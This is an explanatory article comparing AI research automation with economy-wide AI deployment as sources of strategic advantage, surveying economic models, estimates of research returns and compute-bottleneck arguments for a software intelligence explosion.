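# AI research automation versus economy-wide deployment as the source of strategic advantage

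## Two ways AI could give one actor an advantage over others

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, run and interpret the research that produces better AI. Economy-wide deployment means using AI systems for ordinary paid work, such as handling insurance claims, drafting contracts or keeping accounts. Researchers and company leaders disagree about which matters more. Some expect whoever automates AI research first to gain a growing lead, because better AI will then build still better AI. Others expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, and think the money and chips this work brings in will determine how fast everything else advances, including research.

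Strategic advantage is an actor's ability to get its way against rivals, customers or governments. It is relative, so if every company's AI became twice as useful overnight, the world would be richer but no company would gain an advantage over the others. Much of the writing on the subject is about other questions, such as how fast the economy will grow or how many diseases AI will help cure, and the conclusions don't necessarily apply to strategic advantage.

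### The research loop and the deployment loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the research loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task with a scoring rule. A model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. So today's models write the tasks that train the next model, which can then write more and harder tasks.

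The anecdote covers one turn of the loop, and observers disagree about whether each turn is faster than the last. Some see the start of runaway self-improvement, while others see a software tool comparable to the spreadsheet that replaced paper. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, up to full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process. They divide the work roughly between research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, and research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering.

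As an example of the deployment loop, suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on processing claims. A developer offers to do the same work for $4 million using an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Running the agent costs the developer $2 million. The insurer saves $6 million, and the developer makes a profit of $2 million, which it spends on chips, data and research. Its next model can also assess risks and price policies, so the insurer pays it to do more work and the developer has more to reinvest.

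Something similar could happen to a whole economy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold, mainly through a workforce that can expand the way capital does. A country cannot quickly double its human workers, but it can build more chips, run more AI workers on them, and use part of their output to build still more chips.

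The research loop can run inside one company, on chips it already has. Toner and colleagues therefore warn that a great acceleration could happen in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. The deployment loop depends on customers, chip factories and power stations, so Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect it to be highly visible. Their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, predicts several waves of disruptive automation before AI transforms science or growth.

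An actor can pursue both loops at once, since sales pay for research and research improves the products. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes intermediate cases. In one, AI improves chip technology. A "full stack" version adds investment in chip manufacturing and in capital generally. The full-stack version is close to what Erdil and Barnett think likely.

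### Developers, holders of compute, distributors and deployers

Four kinds of actor stand to gain or lose. Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Holders of compute make, own or rent out AI chips and data centres. For example, Nvidia designs chips and Amazon rents them out. Distributors control the channels through which users reach AI, such as operating systems, office suites and cloud marketplaces. Deployers are firms or public bodies that use AI in their own work, such as the insurer above, a hospital or a tax office.

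These are roles, and one company can fill several. Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and rents them out, reaches users through Android, Search and its office software, and uses AI to write its own code. It also rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. An event that hurts Google's model business may therefore help its chip rental business, so a forecast that "the AI companies" will win or lose is of little use unless it specifies the role.

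### What the chips are for

"Compute" means the calculating capacity of chips, and AI developers use it in three ways. Training compute produces a finished model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of examples and practice tasks. Experimental compute tests research ideas, often in small trial runs, before a full training run. Inference compute runs a trained model for customers or for the developer's own staff.

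Automated research uses both inference compute, to run the AI researchers, and experimental compute, to test their ideas. A developer could have a hundred thousand AI researchers but too few chips to keep most of them working.

Serving customers takes the same chips as AI research, so a chip that is processing claims can't test a new training method at the same time. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed that if automated research crossed a defined danger threshold, government should encourage companies to move chips and talent out of the riskiest internal research. Some would go to safety work, and some to serving outside users and building applications for them.

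More chips are one route to a better model. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets to the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer that quadruples its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency multiplies its effective compute by twelve. Likewise, a developer with a third of its competitor's chips matches the competitor's effective compute if its algorithms are three times as efficient, and exceeds it if they are more efficient than that.

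The research loop mainly improves efficiency, while the deployment loop mainly increases the number of chips. The owner of an algorithmic improvement can apply it at once to every suitable chip it has, but so can a rival who reads about it, hires someone who knows it or steals it. Adding chips takes factories, electricity and years of construction, so an advantage in chips is slower to gain but also slower for a rival to copy.

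### Value, profit, growth and power

People in this debate often conflate four quantities. Social value is the total benefit to everyone, including benefits nobody pays for. Private profit is what a seller keeps after costs. Economic growth is the rate at which total output rises, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Relative power is one actor's ability to prevail over another, and this is what strategic advantage refers to.

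These differ in the insurer's case. Work that used to take $10 million of resources a year now takes $2 million, so society gains up to $8 million a year, provided that the former claims staff find equally useful work. The developer's profit is $2 million. The effect on growth depends on what the staff do next and how the savings are used. If every other insurer buys the same agent, policyholders get most of the saving through competition, and no insurer gains an advantage over another. But if the insurer can no longer process a claim without this developer's agent, and no substitute exists, the developer can dictate terms whether its profit is $2 million or zero.

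Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and it is now in practically every electronic device. Its owner licensed it widely and competitors learned to make it, so no single company or country became dominant, even though the benefit was too large to measure. Wartime codebreaking was nearly the reverse. The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park produced nothing for sale and added almost nothing to economic output, but their side could read messages that the enemy believed secret. The advantage depended on how few people had it, because much of it would have cancelled out if both sides had read each other's messages equally well. I. J. Good, who later wrote the classic description of the research loop, was one of those codebreakers, as CSER's *Humanity’s last invention and our uncertain future* mentions.

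Arguments about AI blur these distinctions in several places. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research and development (R&D) goes to people other than the company that paid for it, and they infer from this gap between social value and private profit that companies will have less reason to use AI for R&D. This is a good point about a drug whose patent expires or a discovery that anyone may use, but it applies less to a training method that an AI developer keeps to itself and uses in its own next model.

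A commenter on the Forum reply argued that if AI cures cancer, the value to humanity will probably far exceed what economic figures show. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho go further in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They write that GDP may be a poor proxy for the things people care about, such as when a particular medical or military technology arrives, and they quote the observation that measured growth could even fall during full automation.

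*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* accepts that broad automation may add more to growth, but argues that automating research in a few strategic fields (AI, chip design, cyber operations, weapons) would add more to national power. That is plausible for a short contest. In a long one, a larger economy also pays for more chips and weapons, and the reply does not estimate how the two effects compare.

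The worry about a single company resembles the codebreaking case. IFP argues that if a developer's internal models are far more advanced than any the public can use, the company could gain a large degree of economic power, or an edge in narrower fields such as cyber operations and social persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative. The argument does not require the internal models to earn revenue.

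### Where the two views come from

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind." This argument establishes that the machine could make improvements, but not how large each improvement would be, how long it would take, or how many experiments it would require.

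Sixty years later, AI companies are pursuing the idea. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It uses the term recursive self-improvement only for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point.

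The leaders of the big AI developers have stressed research for years, but not always research on AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about medicine and human welfare in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Lockwood quotes the essay's central prediction in his notes on it, that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, talked in an interview about curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that faster scientific progress "may surpass everything else" among AI's effects.

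These are claims about social value. AI could cure most diseases whether or not one developer dominates. The commenter on the Forum reply complained, with some justification, that Erdil and Barnett had treated the three executives as opponents in a debate about economic shares, though the executives had never taken part in one.

Later statements address the automation of AI research more directly. In an essay excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), Altman suggested that the use of advanced AI to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes a feedback loop "gathering steam month by month". In the passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei thought the loop might be one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

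Two papers from March 2025 set out the opposing cases. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that AI systems able to do all of AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up through better software alone, without additional chips. Erdil and Barnett, responding to the wider enthusiasm for automating research, argued that R&D contributes less to growth than people assume, and that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will also be able to do most other jobs, which together are worth far more money.

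Their essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. People often cite the essay as Epoch's position, but the newsletter's page states that posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. Epoch's staff hold differing views. An episode of its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, is titled "Is it 3 years, or 3 decades away?", and in July 2026 Denain and Ho called it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research. Erdil has since left Epoch to co-found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so he now has a commercial stake in the deployment view, as the developers' chief executives do in theirs.

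The two papers disagree less about the research loop than their conclusions suggest. Erdil and Barnett concede that if AI research needed only researchers' effort, a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not. They consider it unlikely because they think research also needs data from experiments, and experiments need chips. The papers disagree about how far algorithmic efficiency can rise while the stock of chips stays the same.

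## How automated AI research could speed itself up

If a developer stops adding chips and hands its research over to its own AI systems, each improvement they make to AI adds to its research effort. But improvements also get harder to find, because researchers usually make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up. Progress keeps speeding up only if the extra effort more than makes up for the extra difficulty. Economists have compared these effects in other industries for decades, and several researchers have now done the same for AI.

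### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, the amount by which A rises in a year, written Ȧ, is:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

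The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. At 0.6 they would make only about 1.5 times as much, since some of them would duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which is the yearly rise as a proportion of A:

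Ȧ / A = L^λ / A^β

With β at 0.25 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 16%. A fixed staff could keep accelerating progress only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. As Cunningham and colleagues note, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that discoveries make later ones harder, so steady growth has needed an ever larger research workforce. Historical data on software and AI algorithms show the same pattern, as long as people do all the research.

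### Adding AI to the research staff

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. In the Jones equation, the elasticity of Ȧ, the yearly improvement, with respect to A is 1 − β. The growth rate is Ȧ/A, so it rises only if this elasticity is greater than one, meaning that a 1% increase in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, C, to the inputs. Higher algorithmic efficiency gives a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model does more research. Efficiency now affects its own improvement both directly and through capability. To get the total feedback, they multiply the elasticities along each route and add the routes together. Progress keeps speeding up, with no extra people or chips, if

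(effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on Ȧ) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement by 0.75%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability adds 0.1% to the yearly improvement. The total is 0.75 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.95%. Because this is less than 1%, growth still slows, though more gently than it would without AI. If each 1% of capability added 0.15% instead, the total would be 1.05% and growth would accelerate. A company's progress can therefore slow even while its AI does useful research every day and improves as a result.

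Even Good's ultraintelligent machine would only make the capability route stronger, and the total could still be below one.

The total can also exceed one for a while and then fall back. For example, training might have two stages that each use half the compute, with AI good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

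### The return to research

Most writers on the subject reduce the problem to one number, the return to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the Jones equation, r equals λ divided by β, so it is high when extra researchers help a lot and improvements get harder only slowly.

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady pace, growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, r is 1 if both have tripled every year, and 2 if efficiency has quadrupled each time effort doubled.

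Cunningham and colleagues use r to rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The condition simplifies once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. The last two terms then multiply to one, which leaves r > 1.

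If r = 1.2, each doubling of software needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before (2 to the power of 1/1.2). But the previous doubling has doubled the research effort available, so the new one takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89 times as long. If r = 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes about 1.19 times as long as the last.

These small differences compound. If the first doubling takes three months, the eleventh takes just under one month at r = 1.2 and about 17 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that any number of doublings fits into a little over two years. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency at the end of that time. Real software must have some limit, so a realistic forecast must also include a guess about how far away that limit is.

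The example assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of research. If the extra AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work, or wait for chips to run their experiments, the doubling times change more slowly. They still shrink when r is above one and lengthen when r is below one.

### Estimates of r

In a March 2025 paper, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software efficiency had doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown. They arrived at a range of 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's survey of such estimates. Almost all of that range is above the threshold, so they thought a software intelligence explosion was plausible.

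Davidson and Thomas Houlden worked out a more cautious figure in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They doubled this to 2.8, because a developer that trains more efficiently can also train a more capable model. They then raised it to 4 to include gains after the main training run, such as those from fine-tuning and better prompting.

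Three adjustments then lowered the estimate. Past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, but the automated researchers in this scenario would not, which brought the estimate down to 3. Past researchers could also look for easy gains each time larger clusters of chips arrived, and allowing for this brought it to 1.7. Finally, returns would probably get worse as software approached its limits, which brought it to 1.2. The estimated range runs from a third of this figure to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6.

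The final figure is close to the original 1.4, but only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling for capability is a compromise between the results of toy machine-learning experiments and those of studies of human productivity. Without it, the final figure would be about 0.6, well below the threshold.

Other estimates of these returns fall on both sides of the threshold of one. In *Estimating idea production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found returns slightly below it for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli added an estimate based on the cost of both training and running models.

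| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of training and running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

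Ho and Whitfill warn against relying much on such figures, because the available measures of research inputs and outputs are poor. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, a measure of output, range from about threefold a year for the main training run to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, a threefold gain implies r = 1 and a tenfold gain implies r of about 2.1. Inputs are also hard to measure, since AI companies' total headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for their own research.

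### Simulating progress after full automation

Progress accelerates if r is above one, but r alone isn't enough to work out how much progress would fit into a year. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought simulation starts when a developer has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This multiplies the thinking available for research by 900. They assume that the developer's compute stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

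Davidson and Houlden expect research to speed up by much less than 900 times, because thirty researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. A simple version of their model gives a speed-up of about 15 times in software progress. They also used a survey of five AI researchers, whose overall estimates imply a tenfold software speed-up and whose separate estimates for each source of speed-up imply a 28-fold one. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, which they describe as conservative.

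After the initial jump, r determines whether progress accelerates or slows. A further parameter, p, determines how sharply, and it measures how much the pace of research rises when more AI researchers work in parallel. Each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next by this factor:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The worked example above used p = 1, but their median for p is 0.3, which allows for duplicated work and limited experiments. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times when p = 1, so progress accelerates much more gently. They also assume that r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at a ceiling between a million and 10 quadrillion times the starting efficiency. They admit that this ceiling involved a fair amount of guesswork.

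The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year or less, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening in four months or less are about 40% and 10%. All four estimates assume that full automation has happened, so they do not include the chance that it comes late or never.

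The 60% is the probability of three years of AI progress in one year, which does not require self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. A constant sixfold speed-up in software would deliver that in a year, and about 60% of the starting speeds in their range are at least that high. The three-year result therefore depends heavily on the guess about initial speed, provided that r is not so low that progress slows sharply within the year. Ten years of progress in one is harder to reach and usually requires continued acceleration and distant limits on software progress, as well as a fast start.

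The paper appeared on the forum LessWrong as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. A commenter there worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence, and complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, and Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The simulation is more useful for showing how assumptions combine. For example, even a 900-fold increase in research labour produces a single-digit speed-up at the median.

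### Separating what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

A single measure of research effort implies that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that under this usual assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Enough copies of a weak model could also replace a strong one, which seems just as unlikely.

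Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one kind of research work can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, however much compute it has. If it can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold.

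If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. If those chips can do twice as much work as the human staff, total research output can reach at most three times what the humans alone produce, even if AI can do nearly every task.

Each quantity has its own return, and both returns must exceed one. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli then converts the time horizon into a share of research work automated by fitting a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon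 automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

The curve behind that figure rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and much real research has neither. If the fit includes every task over one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return then falls to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

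For efficiency, the margin is much thinner. Tadepalli combines four estimates:

- The compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. This gets half the weight, because it measures the cost of running models and so how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.
- The compute needed to train language models to a fixed level, which has halved about every 8 months.
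- The compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level, which has halved about every 9 months.
- An estimate that counts only improvements that work at any scale of computing, which comes to a gain of just 2.6-fold over the eleven years to 2023.

Together, the estimates imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07. Leaving out the last and lowest estimate, while keeping the relative weights of the others, would raise the return to about 1.26. The result is therefore so close to 1 partly because of how the estimates are weighted.

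Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The returns to efficiency and capability both exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell below one in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is more likely to be the obstacle.

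### The loop's strength in 2026

Tadepalli's condition describes the loop's long-run outcome, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They have values for two of the three terms in their condition.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI derives from models' results on many benchmarks. Across models, the exponential of the ECI has an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to effective compute. Because this figure depends on how the ECI is scaled, it is not comparable with elasticities on other scales.

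The remaining term is the extra research effort that comes from one more ECI point. It must be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To average 15% per point, the gain would have had to be around tenfold.

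Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity. The figure also covers only the human part of research, and faster engineers don't provide more chips for experiments. Both points suggest the true average is below 9%.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the return over those nine would have been at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return probably is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They find that the loop has on average been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration since coding agents appeared, but they do not rule it out in the near future.

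### Why the results differ

The 60%, the 49% and the shortfall from 15% to 9% are compatible because they refer to different stages of automation. At full automation, 1% more efficiency brings 1% more research effort. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it brings only about 0.6%, because people still do much of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak today and become strong enough later, even if r never changed. Tadepalli's capability return is about how quickly the gap between 0.6% and 1% closes.

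The calculations also measure different things under similar names. In the Forethought simulation, "software" includes gains in capability, converted into an equivalent number of extra AI workers. Software in this sense was already doubling every three months before automation, a 16-fold rise each year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual rise in algorithmic efficiency. An r of 1.2 in one paper is therefore not quite the same quantity as an r of 1.07 in another.

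Both 2026 calibrations depend heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. In Tadepalli's draws, the share that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would together remove 24%.

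The result of the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If this compute already makes up a large part of research effort, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

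The three papers also differ over experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues count it as part of research effort, and Tadepalli leaves it out. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though less and less effectively.

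## How limits on computing power could slow automated research

Theory rarely predicts which changes will improve an AI model, so researchers have to test them by training models, which requires chips. If automated researchers depend on these trials as much as people do, their research can progress only a little faster than the developer's chip supply grows. Research could speed up on the developer's existing chips if automated researchers can make up for missing trials by thinking more.

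The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is near zero for taxi drivers and taxis, because a firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. When the elasticity is above one, either input can largely replace the other, but when it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

### What unlimited labour could add

Let L be research labour, human or automated, and E experimental compute, with both equal to 1 at the start. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula for research output, R, is:

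R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity is σ (sigma), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term with L in it shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, research output can never exceed

(1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, 1/γ is 2. At an elasticity of 0.7, the exponent is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and 2^2.33 is about 5. An unlimited number of researchers would therefore produce about five times as much research as the present staff. The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level, with equal weights and fixed compute.

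| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.4, increasing labour tenfold while computing power stays fixed achieves nearly all the gain that additional labour could ever produce. At 0.9 the possible gain is still limited, but even a thousandfold increase in labour falls far short of that limit.

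A ceiling slows progress well before research reaches it. The condition r > 1 was based on the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, but the gain is smaller if experiments stay fixed. With equal weights on labour and experiments, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research output, which raises the threshold for r from 1 to 2. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, then once labour has grown tenfold, 1% more adds only about 0.27%, and the threshold rises to about 3.7. None of the central estimates of r in the previous section reaches 2, although some already include a deduction for fixed compute.

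### A figure from manufacturing

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett took 0.7 from a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett concluded that at this value any software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but the requirement that r exceed 3.7 leads to a similar conclusion.

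They also admit that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. Their evidence from AI is that, among software fields, it has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This correlation suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how hard they are to replace.

Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives reasons to distrust applying such estimates to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. They also measure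 the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the middling one. If they are right, better researchers alone would be enough to exceed the ceiling of five.

Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities of substitution. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related criticism that the CES formula is static, while an intelligence explosion unfolds over time.

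Davidson's own range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. He chose this range partly by working backwards from a ceiling that seemed believable, so it is a judgement about AI research rather than a measurement.

The equal weights are also open to challenge. A commenter on Davidson's post imagined a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee. Bob could apply the same formula and conclude that no number of brilliant colleagues would make research more than a few times faster than his own. Real companies, with thousands of staff, surely exceed that. The ceiling depends on whether research today is short of people or chips. At an elasticity of 0.7, a weight of one quarter on compute raises the ceiling from 5 to about 25, and a weight of three quarters lowers it to 2. Spending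 is a rough guide to the weights, since a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would imply a weight of two thirds on compute and a ceiling of about 2.6.

### Attempts to measure the figure in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A figure above one means that companies readily replaced labour with compute.

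Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity was 2.58. If that is correct, compute is not a hard limit, and acceleration depends on r. But as frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about them, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments by their size relative to the company's largest training runs. This gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

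The same data can give both answers because the two versions measure the price of an experiment differently. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell while companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing. This is consistent with computing being a good replacement for staff. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments too, as they would if they could not do without them.

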